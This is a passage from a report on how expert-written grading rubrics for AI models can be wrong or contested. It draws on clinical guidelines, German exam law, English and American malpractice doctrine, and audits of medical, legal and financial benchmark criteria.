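| Recommendation | Example | What a criterion can reward |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Folate before and during pregnancy | Recommending the treatment, unless the case gives a reason not to |
| Conditional | Chemotherapy for early breast cancer | Explaining the trade-off and helping the patient choose |

GRADE's handbook warns that nobody who evaluates doctors should apply recommendations "by rote or in a blanket fashion", because even a strong one will be a mistake for some patients. A few such patients have little effect on a hospital's score, which is an average over hundreds, but a criterion for a single case will be wrong if that patient is one of them. However, the rubric's author knows the case in advance and can check whether it is an exception. The *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* says that a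 clinician who departs from a strong recommendation should document the reason. A rubric could similarly give credit to an answer that departs from the recommendation for a medically sound reason.

*Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) argues that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion could build regional biases and individual doctors' habits into the reward used to train AI. It proposes linking each criterion to a guideline and its GRADE rating, weighting scores by the evidence, and allowing the context of a case to override the guideline.

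Linking criteria to guidelines would make the criteria easier to check. Weighting by certainty of evidence is less promising for contested criteria, because a conditional recommendation with excellent evidence could still get full points. Cutting a criterion's points also may not weaken its effect on training, as the eight-answer example showed. Changing what the criterion rewards, as Andrews and colleagues suggest for quality measures, avoids both problems.

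### One trial, two opposite recommendations

Andrews and colleagues describe two panels in the same broader guideline project that used the same trial. The trial compared aspirin with clopidogrel, another drug that helps prevent blood clots. It enrolled patients with a threatened stroke and patients with peripheral vascular disease, which narrows arteries outside the heart and brain. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel over aspirin, and the vascular panel recommended the reverse.

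The stroke panel placed a high value on a small reduction in strokes and a low value on saving money, while the vascular panel placed a high value on avoiding large costs for small benefits. Neither panel had misread the trial, and Andrews and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate given the values each panel stated.

Now suppose a patient has had a threatened stroke and also has peripheral vascular disease, so both recommendations apply. Supporters of each might write these criteria:

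- Stroke panel: "Recommends clopidogrel rather than aspirin."
- Vascular panel: "Recommends aspirin rather than clopidogrel."

Each criterion takes points from an answer that the other panel would consider correct. Both panels could accept this pair instead:

- "States that clopidogrel prevents slightly more vascular events than aspirin but costs more."
- "Recommends one of the two drugs and explains how the choice depends on the value of that benefit compared with the cost."

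The new criteria still penalize factual errors. An answer fails the first criterion if it recommends aspirin on the grounds that the two drugs work equally well. Neutral criteria are often suspected of rewarding evasion, but an answer that only lists the options fails the second. GRADE's handbook encourages panels to make a recommendation even when the choice is close, since patients and doctors have to decide anyway.

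A recommendation can also be firm and still allow exceptions. Andrews and colleagues quote an example from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, about achalasia, a disorder that makes swallowing difficult. It suggests surgery for most healthy patients who are having an invasive procedure, but adds that patients can reasonably choose to have the muscle stretched with a balloon if they want to avoid surgery and accept a higher risk that the problem will persist or return. A criterion modeled on this wording would reward a response for making a clear recommendation and stating when it changes.

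GRADE's handbook considers adults with a severe inherited anemia who can either continue regular transfusions or have a transplant that may cure them but carries a 33% risk of early death. Patients may react so differently to that risk that the only sensible recommendation is to discuss what each patient wants. Any grading criterion that favored one treatment for all such patients would be contested.

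The aspirin example also shows that a dispute can fade without a new trial. The vascular panel based its advice on the price of clopidogrel, and cheap generic versions have since become available. If a rubric copied the advice without the reason, reviewers would have no sign that it needed rechecking. The shared criterion's statement that clopidogrel "costs more" also needs rechecking, but reviewers can at least see it.

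### Experts can agree and be wrong

For years, many doctors prescribed hormones to women after menopause partly to protect them from heart disease. Observational studies supported this belief, since women who took hormones had less heart disease than women who didn't. But women who chose to take hormones also tended to be healthier in other ways. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomized trial in the United States, stopped its test of combined estrogen and progestin early. The women who took the hormones had more heart disease and more breast cancer than those who took a placebo.

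In the 1990s, a panel of good doctors could have approved a criterion that rewarded recommending hormones to prevent heart disease. *GRADE*, an overview of the rating system by its developers, uses the case as an example of how recommendations go wrong when the people writing them pay too little attention to the quality of the evidence. Rating the certainty of the evidence wouldn't have given doctors the right answer, but it would have shown them that the benefit wasn't established. A later trial refuted that benefit, but hormones still relieve hot flashes, so a reviewer today would need to know which benefit a criterion claims.

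### The four-hour rule for pneumonia

American hospitals have shown what can happen when a doubtful standard becomes a target. In 2003 the Infectious Diseases Society of America recommended that patients with pneumonia get antibiotics within four hours of hospitalization. Insurers tied payments to the recommendation, and from 2004 a national program published each hospital's score.

The goal was reasonable, since antibiotics treat bacterial pneumonia and delay can be dangerous. A study of nearly 14,000 Medicare patients also seemed to support the cutoff. *The case for faster treatment for community acquired pneumonia*, in Today's Hospitalist, reports that among patients who hadn't already had antibiotics, 11.6% of those treated within four hours died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those treated later. But the study was observational. Patients with obvious pneumonia may get treated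 sooner than patients with confusing symptoms, and the two groups may differ in other ways that affect survival.

The score also gave doctors a reason to start antibiotics before they were sure of the diagnosis. It measured the share of patients discharged with a pneumonia diagnosis who had received their first dose within four hours of arrival. A late dose for a patient with pneumonia lowered the score, but an unnecessary dose for a patient who turned out to have heart failure didn't affect it, because that patient wasn't counted.

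Two studies of admitted patients found signs of this. Kanwar, Brar and colleagues (2007), in *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, compared 518 patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis in the first half of 2003, before the guideline, or in the first half of 2005, after it:

| | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
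| No sign of pneumonia on the chest X-ray | 20.6% | 28.5% |
| Pneumonia as the final diagnosis | 75.9% | 58.9% |

Speed improved, but more of the patients turned out not to have pneumonia. Deaths didn't change significantly.

*Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) compared 255 patients from a period when the target for the first antibiotic dose was eight hours with 293 from a period when it was four. Under the shorter target, the odds that a patient met standard criteria for pneumonia on admission were 39% lower, which suggests that diagnosis became less accurate. The average time to the first dose hardly changed, from 167 minutes to 158. Both studies compared one period with another, though, so other changes in the hospitals could have contributed.

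*Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009), a larger national study, found no such effect. It analyzed 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of visits before public reporting and 11% afterward, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% afterward. Neither difference was statistically significant. Hospitals with better scores mainly had shorter waits for everyone, which is a real improvement.

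The findings can be partly reconciled. The national survey didn't record whether each diagnosis was correct, and it couldn't identify hospitals with money at stake. However, its total held steady, which makes a large nationwide rise in false diagnoses unlikely, because missed cases would have had to rise by about the same amount. The rule probably led to misdiagnosis in some hospitals, but there is no good evidence that it did so everywhere.

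The evidence for the cutoff itself was weak. *Evidence behind the 4-hour rule for initiation of antibiotic therapy* (2008) reviewed 13 observational studies and found conflicting results. One weak study reported a large benefit from early antibiotics. The only prospective study that adjusted for severity of illness found higher mortality with early treatment. The review still encouraged prompt antibiotics for confirmed pneumonia but found no justification for giving the four-hour limit such priority.

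The bodies responsible for the measure extended the limit to six hours and excluded patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. The Infectious Diseases Society dropped the time limit and recommended only that patients get their first dose in the emergency department. The exclusion was probably the better fix, because it dealt directly with the patients for whom the rule made least sense. Prompt treatment of pneumonia remained a sound standard, but it was a mistake to apply a precise deadline to people before anyone knew whether they had pneumonia.

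Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI relies too much on expert opinion and guidelines, and that developers should train and test models on what happened to patients after treatment. Outcomes can expose errors that experts share, but records of patients' outcomes also supported both the hormone and antibiotic mistakes. Randomized trials, which Kaul and Khurshid also want developers to use, are much better at showing whether the treatment caused the difference in outcomes.

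### How often do doctors follow guidelines?

Even where good guidelines exist, patients often don't get the recommended care. In 2003 a team led by Elizabeth McGlynn at the research institute RAND reported that adults in 12 US metropolitan areas received about 55% of recommended care. The figure was 57% in the Australian CareTrack study, published in 2012.

The remaining 43 to 45% is not a rate of medical error, because it can include appropriate care. A patient may refuse a treatment after a careful discussion, or have a second illness that makes it dangerous. A doctor may have a good reason for not following a recommendation but not write it down, so a reviewer who has only the records will count a failure. If the recommendation was conditional, some patients should have chosen something else.

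Many of these departures are plain omissions, so they aren't evidence of legitimate disagreement either. The heart attack patients who went home without a beta-blocker, despite being ideal candidates for one, are an example. A doctor who forgot to prescribe the drug may still believe it works. We therefore can't tell from an adherence rate whether a criterion is contested.

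## When is a legal or professional answer defensible although it departs from the model answer?

Courts often have to decide whether someone who departed from the expected answer had good enough reasons, which an adherence rate can't show. Candidates sue over failed exams, and patients sue doctors who didn't treat them as other doctors would have. German law has a rule for exam cases that fits rubrics closely, and English and American courts have developed several tests for medical cases.

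### The right to a different answer

A candidate in a German law exam reads a description of a dispute and writes an opinion on how the law resolves it. Examiners usually have a model solution, and they grade each opinion from 0 to 18 points, with 4 needed to pass. Courts and scholars disagree about many of the legal questions involved, so a candidate can reach a different result from the model solution without making a mistake.

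Under the German rule of answer latitude (*Antwortspielraum*), examiners must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently with weighty reasons (Nagl, 2026, *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*). A candidate who argues weakly for a defensible result may still earn fewer points than one who argues well for it.

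The rule against marking a defensible view as indefensible dates from April 17, 1991, when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court issued two decisions, one about law exams in Lower Saxony and Hamburg and the other about a multiple-choice exam for medical students. According to Rozek (2023), in *Prüfungsrecht als konkretisiertes Verfassungsrecht*, the Federal Administrative Court had until then let examiners decide what was right or wrong, provided they stayed within what scholars could seriously discuss. It recognized no such general rule and stepped in only when an examiner's mistake was so glaring that the result was plainly untenable.

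The Constitutional Court rejected this approach because these exams control entry to a profession, and the constitution protects the freedom to choose one. The state may turn away people who lack the necessary knowledge, but a candidate who gives a well-founded answer to a disputed question shouldn't be kept out of the profession because the examiner disagrees.

Judges now check for themselves whether an answer was defensible, with the help of expert witnesses if necessary. According to Landesanwaltschaft Bayern (2018), which represents the state of Bavaria in court, defensibility depends on the current state of the discipline, and the examiner's own view is not decisive. This report uses a similar definition of a defensible position for rubric criteria.

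Examiners keep the final say on other matters, such as how difficult the task was, how persuasive an argument is and how heavily to penalize a gap in knowledge. Rozek explains that they make these judgments by comparing many candidates. A court that regraded one candidate's work by its own standards would be unfair to the others.

VG Würzburg's *Nachprüfung der ersten juristischen Staatsprüfung* (2020), a ruling by a Bavarian administrative court, applies this division to a candidate who had failed her final attempt with 3 points on each of six papers. The court rejected her challenges to all six. In a paper on tenancy law, the examiners had expected her to discuss a particular claim for unjust enrichment. She argued that she could skip it because it obviously didn't apply, but the court held that examiners decide which issues a task requires candidates to discuss. She also argued that her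 many objections together amounted to a grading error, even if none did alone. The court called this absurd, since anyone could then win by listing enough complaints, however weak.

A rubric for the tenancy paper could contain either of these criteria:

- "Discusses whether the landlord has a claim for unjust enrichment."
- "Concludes that the landlord has no claim for unjust enrichment."

The first criterion reflects its author's view of what the task is about, which German courts would largely decline to review. The second states a position on the law. If the opposite conclusion is also defensible, graders may not mark it wrong under the principle of answer latitude, and the criterion is contested.

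Nagl proposes awarding points for the argument instead of the result. An answer earns them by stating the legal requirement, applying it to the facts and weighing the objections. The risk is that a well-organized argument can contain a serious mistake. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, Karp and colleagues gave a grading model an exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The model gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, whereas the committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. A rubric that credits arguments may therefore need a list of errors serious enough to fail an answer, although nobody has tested whether such a list would have made the model fail these three judgments.

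Candidates can't argue for their answers in a multiple-choice exam, so examiners have to deal with defensible alternatives when they write the questions. Under a guide from DH.NRW, a partnership of universities in North Rhine-Westphalia, a question with one keyed answer must not have several defensible options, a fault that corresponds to a contested criterion. A separate rule covers keyed answers that are wrong, which correspond to wrong criteria.

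### Counting a mistake once

Suppose a buyer owes €10,000 plus 5% interest. A candidate misreads the contract price as €12,000 and correctly calculates the interest on that sum as €600. The interest should be €500, but the candidate's only mistake was the price. German lawyers call the wrong interest figure a follow-on error (*Folgefehler*), and an examiner who penalizes it as a new mistake counts the first one twice. Courts forbid this, though they let examiners decide how much a follow-on error should still count.

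Rubrics can easily break this rule. Take three criteria:

- States that the price is €10,000: 3 points
- States that the interest is €500: 2 points
- States that the total is €10,500: 2 points

An answer with one misreading loses all 7 points because each criterion includes the expected fact, which is otherwise a sensible practice. The author could avoid the double penalty by changing the second criterion to "Calculates 5% interest on the price the answer has determined" and the third to "Adds the interest to that price".

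An AI model may not deserve the same leniency as a law student, however. The German rule keeps one slip from ruining a person's career. A buyer who relies on the AI's answer and pays €12,600 gains nothing from the consistency of its later steps. An author who cares most about the final figure could reasonably put a large share of the points on the total, as one of the financial analysts quoted earlier wanted, but that should be a deliberate choice. In the original list, the answer loses 7 points for the misreading only because the author happened to write three criteria.

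### When a good answer never reaches half the rubric

An answer can rightly omit a step that its earlier conclusion makes unnecessary. In Nagl's example, question A is worth 4 points and determines whether step B, worth 6, arises. Suppose A is whether a buyer's email accepted a seller's offer, and B is whether the seller then broke the contract. An answer that concludes the email wasn't an acceptance has no reason to discuss B, because there was no contract to break.

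If the email is ambiguous and both readings are defensible, a candidate could argue convincingly that the buyer was only asking for more information, and stop there. She would earn all 4 points for A but lose the remaining 6 of the 10 points for not discussing the breach of a contract that, on her sound argument, never existed.

The obvious fix, dropping B and grading her out of 4, gives her 100%. Another candidate finds that there was a contract, argues the point equally well, and earns 4 of the 6 points for a competent but incomplete discussion of the breach. His 8 out of 10 is then the lower score, although he did more than she did and lost points only on a step she never had to attempt.

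In training, the choice between the two totals can reverse what the model learns. Imagine eight sampled answers, four like hers and four like his, with rewards computed from the points and advantages calculated by GRPO as before:

| Total used for the first candidate | Reward for "no contract" | Reward for "contract" | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | -1 and +1 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | +1 and -1 |

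Training pushes the policy toward finding a contract if the total is 10 and equally hard against finding one if the total is 4, although no expert has decided that either reading of the email is better.

The rubric needs a rule, set by the examiner, that gives both paths a comparable chance to earn points. Nagl recommends weighting the steps on each path so that equal performance earns equal points, even if one path is longer. The "no contract" path could have six points of its own, including points for answering the best argument that the email was an acceptance and for considering whether the buyer has any claim without a contract. Both candidates would then be graded out of 10.

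If an answer that stops after finding no contract leaves too little to discuss, the task can ask for an auxiliary opinion (*Hilfsgutachten*), in which the candidate assumes there was a contract and analyzes the breach anyway. Every candidate then has to address the breach. For an AI model, one more sentence in the prompt would be enough: "If you find that there was no contract, discuss the breach in the alternative." Lawyers often write this way because a court may not accept their first argument. Adding this instruction is probably the simplest solution where the rubric's author can still edit the task.

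All this assumes that "no contract" is defensible. If the email read "I accept your offer", the same answer would be a mistake, and the missing discussion of the breach would be a follow-on error for which the examiner has to decide the deduction. The judge therefore has to record why B is missing, since marking it only as "not met" would treat both candidates alike. If an answer contradicts itself, for example by denying that there was a contract and then discussing the breach as if there were one, the judge also mustn't choose the path that scores better, because training would then reward such contradictions.

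A good answer may also take a path that nobody foresaw. Nagl would send such answers to the examiner, which is feasible for a class of students but much harder when a policy generates many thousands of answers. As of October 2026, Nagl had found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested on either alternative paths or follow-on errors.

### How far law examiners differ

Human graders need these rules too, because they differ widely when grading the same work. Nagl reports that Klein and Hart had 17 US law professors grade the same essays in 1968 without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, and the reliability of the average of all 17 professors' grades was 0.96.

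This would be expected if each professor's quirks were unrelated to the others'. Averaging the grades of k graders who each have reliability r gives a reliability of kr/(1 + (k-1)r), which at r = 0.58 is 0.96 for 17 graders but only 0.73 for two. A reliable average can still be wrong. If two of the 17 professors had recognized an unusual but sound argument, their colleagues' grades would have outweighed theirs.

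In Germany, Hufeld (2024) had 15 or 16 graders mark each of 15 practice exam scripts with a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on the 18-point scale, enough to separate a failing 3 from a very respectable 9.

Neither result shows how often examiners disagree about the law. Two graders who accept the same legal positions can still give different grades because one is stricter or cares more about structure. Such differences seem to cause some of the spread. In another German practice exam, by Strecker and colleagues, grades were 5.25 points apart in a group without a point scheme and 2.94 points apart in a group with one. But a shared scheme could also narrow the spread by making every grader penalize the same defensible answer. Model judges would not obviously prevent this, since none of the 26 in a Thai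 bar exam study reproduced a defensible minority reading.

### Bolam: a responsible body of opinion

Malpractice courts face a similar problem when expert witnesses disagree about how a doctor should have treated a patient. The classic English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). In 1954, John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to cause a seizure, and the convulsions fractured his hips. The hospital hadn't given him a muscle-relaxing drug, and staff had barely restrained him. Some doctors would have used the drug, but others thought its risks outweighed the benefit. Doctors also disagreed about whether restraint prevented fractures or caused them.

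The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent for following a practice accepted as proper by "a responsible body of medical men skilled in that particular art", even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. English courts have since applied the same test to other professions.

The test was designed to judge what a doctor did, so to evaluate a criterion it must be applied both to an answer that agrees with the criterion and to one that takes the opposite position.

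| The criterion's side | The opposite side | The criterion is |
|---|---|---|
| Defensible | Indefensible | Sound |
| Defensible | Defensible | Contested |
| Indefensible | Either | Wrong |

In 1957, a criterion requiring a muscle relaxant before electroconvulsive therapy would have been contested, because responsible doctors disagreed about using one. Doctors now use relaxants routinely, so the criterion would normally be sound. A court has to judge doctors by what was known when they treated the patient, but a rubric reviewer should use what is known now.

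Bolam's weakness is that it can protect a shared habit. Many respected local specialists could testify that they follow the criterion that a patient should see a cardiologist every three months. That might satisfy Bolam even if none of them could give a medical reason for the schedule.

Negligence law also sets only a minimum standard. A doctor's answer can meet it and still be vague or poorly explained, and a rubric can fairly reward more than that. Bolam is therefore useful for criteria that choose between competing positions, but not for those that reward doing something especially well.

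### Bolitho: reasons that withstand scrutiny

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, limited the Bolam test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing trouble. Nurses called a doctor, but no doctor came. His heart later stopped, causing severe brain damage. The doctor argued that her absence made no difference because she wouldn't have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. Expert witnesses disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have inserted the tube.

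The court held that a judge doesn't have to accept a practice merely because experts testify that they would have followed it. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a "defensible conclusion". In rare cases, a judge may reject an expert opinion that can't withstand logical analysis. The family still lost because the experts who opposed the tube had reasonable grounds. The procedure carried its own risks, and the boy had seemed well between attacks.

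One of the earlier cases the court relied on was *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master*, from Hong Kong, where solicitors commonly handed over a client's money in exchange for another solicitor's promise to send the property documents later. In this case, the other solicitor disappeared with the money. The judges found the firm that had handed over the money negligent, although nearly everyone in the profession worked this way, because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid. A criterion that rewarded advising this practice would have passed under Bolam but not under Bolitho.

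The cardiologists' three-month interval between visits would probably fail the Bolitho test too, unless someone could explain what the visits achieve. But a well-reasoned position based on misleading evidence, such as the 1990s case for prescribing hormones to prevent heart disease, can still pass.

Judges also rarely reject expert opinion, partly because they lack medical training and partly because a finding of negligence has serious consequences for a doctor. Neither reason applies to a medical expert reviewing a rubric. Removing a doubtful criterion harms nobody's career, so the reviewer can demand better reasons than a court would.

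English law no longer applies the *Bolam* test to what doctors tell patients about risks. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about the risks that matter to them and about reasonable alternative treatments. A criterion that penalizes an answer for mentioning a serious risk therefore can't be defended on the grounds that many doctors prefer not to worry their patients. Professional opinion still determines which alternative treatments are reasonable, as the court held in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023).

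### Two schools of thought

Many American states have a similar defense, known as the "two schools of thought" or "respectable minority" doctrine. Pennsylvania's version comes from *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), in which a patient suffered nerve damage after a surgeon used a tourniquet during an operation on his leg. The state's supreme court held that where competent medical authority is divided, doctors may follow a treatment advocated by a "considerable number of recognized and respected professionals" in their field, but it set no minimum number.

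This version requires a considerable number of supporters as well as good reputation, which makes it harder for a fringe treatment to qualify. But a widespread habit easily meets that requirement, so the three-month interval would pass again. A sound position with few supporters could fail, and a criterion that penalized it would then look uncontested. This matters most in small specialties and soon after a discovery, when few doctors have had time to change their minds.

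The Texas Supreme Court had rejected this kind of counting in *Hood v. Phillips* (1977), partly because it could lead jurors to think that a poll of doctors sets the standard. It asked instead what a reasonable and prudent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. German exam law likewise doesn't require a candidate who gives good reasons for a minority view to show that many scholars share it.

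All these tests depend on what experts already believe. Kaul and Khurshid point out that when developers treat human opinion as the truth, it becomes hard even to recognize a medical AI system that performs better than any expert. For example, if a model correctly proposed a treatment that no doctor had yet considered, no school of thought would support it.

### Guidelines as evidence

In 2024, the American Law Institute, an influential private organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. A restatement sets out general principles that courts may choose to adopt. The malpractice restatement defines reasonable care by the skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent in similar circumstances. It lets a jury find that a customary practice falls short of that standard, and it treats clinical guidelines as evidence of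 reasonable care, but not as decisive.

For a rubric, this would mean that a guideline supports a criterion but can still be rebutted. In 2004, a rubric writer could have defended the criterion "Recommends antibiotics within four hours of arrival for suspected pneumonia" by citing the Infectious Diseases Society's guideline. A critic could have replied that the evidence was only observational and the diagnosis often uncertain. The diagnostic uncertainty alone should have been enough reason to reword the criterion.

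Reviewers may not look beyond the guideline a criterion cites. Jurors and rubric reviewers may find the name of a respected medical society more persuasive than an argument about study design, so a criterion based on a weak guideline could easily pass. A rubric author can also accurately cite a sound guideline for a criterion it doesn't support, for example by treating a conditional recommendation as a strong one.

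## How often are expert criteria wrong or disputed?

Several research teams have checked expert criteria or exam answer keys for faults. The share they found faulty ranges from about 3% to 16%, partly because each team counted something different.

| Audit | What it covered | Result | Does it separate wrong from contested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaul and Khurshid | 985 medical criteria | Guidelines contradicted 2.8% and reported a lack of consensus or evidence on 0.9% | Partly |
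| *PRBench* | Legal and financial criteria | A second expert rejected 6.1% | No |
| Lee and colleagues | 45 financial rubrics | 3 rubrics (6.7%) contained a factual error | It counts only factual errors |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 physics answer keys | 16 keys (16%) were faulty, and a few other questions had several defensible answers | Yes, but for keys, not criteria |

### Medical criteria checked against guidelines

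HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, has 525 conversations started by health professionals and 1,135 criteria for grading the replies. Kaul and Khurshid wanted to know whether these criteria drew on doctors' own experience or mostly repeated guidelines. They set aside 150 criteria about other matters, such as formatting. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to compare the remaining 985 with guidelines and similar documents, and inspected its results by hand.

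| Result | Criteria | Share of the 985 |
|---|---|---|
| A passage in the guideline supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| The guideline doesn't mention the point | 67 | 6.8% |
| The guideline contradicts the criterion | 28 | 2.8% |
| The guideline reports a lack of consensus or evidence | 9 | 0.9% |

Kaul and Khurshid allow for an error rate of up to 3% in this sorting, so they claim support for only 86% of the criteria. A 3% error rate would mean about 30 misclassified criteria, more than the 28 in the "contradicts" row. The large share of supported criteria is therefore fairly reliable, but the number of contradicted ones could be quite inaccurate.

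A criterion can contradict a guideline and still be right, because the guideline may be out of date. For example, the 2018 American cholesterol guideline focuses on LDL cholesterol. Many researchers now prefer to measure apoB, a protein that shows how many artery-clogging particles are in the blood, and a 2021 guideline made it a joint primary measure. A criterion that rewards judging a patient's risk by apoB could fail a check against the 2018 guideline but pass one against the 2021 guideline.

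A patient may also be an exception to the guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet who was taking five drugs. One was diltiazem, which can cause swelling, and another was the diuretic furosemide, which was treating the swelling but worsening her potassium deficiency. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem and lowered the furosemide dose, which treated both her heart condition and the swelling. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites guidelines, advised raising the furosemide dose instead. A criterion that rewarded lowering the dose would have been right for her, even though it conflicted with this guideline-based advice.

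A criterion can also be wrong even if a guideline supports it, because the guideline itself may be mistaken, like the four-hour rule for pneumonia. Comparing criteria with guidelines is especially poor at finding such mistakes if the experts took their criteria from guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that they did, because doctors' care follows guidelines far less often than the criteria do.

A guideline may also be sound but not apply to the patient. In another of their examples, OpenEvidence recommended a statin for a 37-year-old man, citing a passage about people whose coronary calcium score is in the top quarter for their group. The man's score was that high, but he was three years too young for the passage to apply. A statin may still have been a good choice for him, but this passage was not evidence for that. A search for matching text could easily miss the age limit.

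*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a review designed to catch this fault. An AI auditor compares each criterion with its source and labels it "verified", "insufficient evidence" or "applicability mismatch". Physicians check the findings and revise the rubric until it passes. People also find applicability hard to judge. When three physicians graded a model's answers, they agreed less about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly (kappa 0.48 to 0.69) than about whether it had found the right evidence (0.64 to 0.81). A kappa of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and both ranges here are imprecise.

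None of the three labels identifies a contested criterion. If a guideline conditionally recommends a treatment and a criterion requires it, an auditor could find a supporting passage and mark the criterion "verified". Some of the 881 supported criteria in HealthBench Professional may be contested in this way. The nine on which guidelines reported a lack of consensus or evidence are the most obvious candidates, but even these need to be checked individually. Where evidence is missing, experts may have good reasons for different positions, or nobody may have a good reason for the position the criterion rewards.

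The 2.8% figure may also be lower than the rate for ordinary rubrics. At least three physicians adjudicated every example over three rounds, according to OpenMFM's review of the benchmark, *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The rubrics are also short, with about two criteria per conversation, so the writers may have kept only the points they were sure of. In the original HealthBench, by contrast, most criteria come from a physician writing for a single conversation (*When Rubrics Fail*, 2026).

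### What a second expert's rejection means

*PRBench*, from the data company Scale AI, has 1,100 legal and financial tasks with 19,356 criteria. After a second expert had reviewed and edited each task, independent experts did a final agree-or-disagree check and accepted 93.9% of the criteria.

"Agree" meant that a criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task. The 6.1% that experts rejected therefore combines criteria they considered false, one-sided on a matter of real dispute, badly worded or irrelevant.

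Even without the badly worded and irrelevant criteria, the figure wouldn't show how many were wrong. Suppose reviewers reject every wrong criterion and half of the contested ones, because experts on those questions are evenly split. Then:

share rejected = share wrong + (share contested / 2)

If reviewers reject every wrong criterion and half of the contested ones, a rejection rate of 6.1% could mean that 6.1% of the criteria are wrong and none are contested, or that none are wrong and 12.2% are contested. The true share of either kind could be higher than these examples suggest, because real reviewers miss some errors and many will accept a contested criterion they disagree with if they consider its position reasonable.

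In one of the benchmark's published rubrics, a reviewer's "agree" can mean different things for different criteria. The task is to explain how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock. One criterion gives 10 points for the correct formula for the liquidity ratio, a definition that a reviewer can confirm by looking it up. Another gives 7 points for the "correct order" in which to use secured borrowing: same-day loans first, then longer ones only if the bank still needs them. Some bankers might defend securing longer loans early, before lenders withdraw, so a reviewer who agrees with the rubric's order may only share its author's preference.

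The experts also wrote a short reason for each verdict. Using these reasons to sort the rejected criteria into false, one-sided, badly worded and irrelevant ones would give a first estimate of how common each fault is, without new reviews. The estimate would miss contested criteria that the reviewer agreed with.

PRBench rubrics average 17.6 criteria, so at a rejection rate of 6.1%, a typical rubric would contain about one criterion that a second expert rejects. If rejections fell at random, about two-thirds of rubrics would have at least one rejected criterion. The real share is probably lower, since a careless author is likely to make several mistakes in the same rubric. But even one bad criterion can matter in training, as the eight-answer example showed.

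### Errors in 3 of 45 financial rubrics

The Shake Shack and Tesla errors described earlier come from a comparison in which Lee and colleagues asked three analysts to review 45 expert rubrics, 15 from each of three financial benchmarks. The third error they report is in a rubric about Intel, which states that revenue fell in 2024 in the company's data center and networking divisions, when it grew in both.

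Lee and colleagues used the companies' annual reports to confirm the Shake Shack and Intel errors before the analysts began their review. The Tesla error emerged during the review because the figure for car sales was inconsistent with the other revenue figures in the same rubric.

The analysts could use an AI assistant with web search to check figures. One did so on every question and another on most, and both found all three errors. The third didn't use it and mentioned none of them. Three errors are too few to prove that looking up the figures is why two analysts found them, but the result suggests that an experienced reader can easily approve a false number. If PRBench's reviewers sometimes judged figures by whether they looked plausible, some of the criteria they accepted are probably wrong.

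Three faulty rubrics in 45 is 6.7%, but the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%. The share of individual criteria that are wrong must be lower, because each rubric contains several. There may be more than three faulty rubrics, since the analysts also questioned figures that Lee and colleagues didn't assess. Lee and colleagues had an interest in the result, because they were comparing expert rubrics with those from their own system. An independent count would therefore be useful, but there isn't much doubt about the errors they found, because anyone can check them in a company's accounts.

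These were all factual errors, so the count doesn't include contested criteria. The analysts also raised objections that might reveal contested criteria, such as objections to awarding points for facts the question hadn't asked for, but nobody assessed which of those objections were defensible.

### Faulty answer keys

Researchers have audited answer keys more than rubrics. Audits of answer keys include HLE-Verified and a model-run audit of medical exams. The physics review by Yeadon and colleagues is the most useful here because it distinguishes wrong keys from questions with several defensible answers.

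The researchers selected the 99 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images, required an exact answer and took several steps of reasoning. The reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them. They set nine questions aside for a pilot study and later dropped 11 of the other 90. Some of the 11 contradicted themselves or made no physical sense. Three described imaginary universes too loosely to have a single answer. Others, including the question about load cycles, had more than one defensible answer. There were at most eight of these, or about 9% of the 90.

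These rates probably don't apply to rubrics. The exam's makers kept questions that the leading AI models of the time had answered incorrectly. This selects for hard questions, but also for questions with a wrong answer key, because a correct answer to one of those is marked wrong. Rubric writers don't usually select their criteria this way.

An exact-answer key also differs from a rubric in that it rejects every answer but one, so a second defensible answer is enough to make it unfair. A rubric can give points for either answer, or for the reasoning. A correct answer fails completely if the key is wrong, but loses only some of its points if a criterion is wrong.

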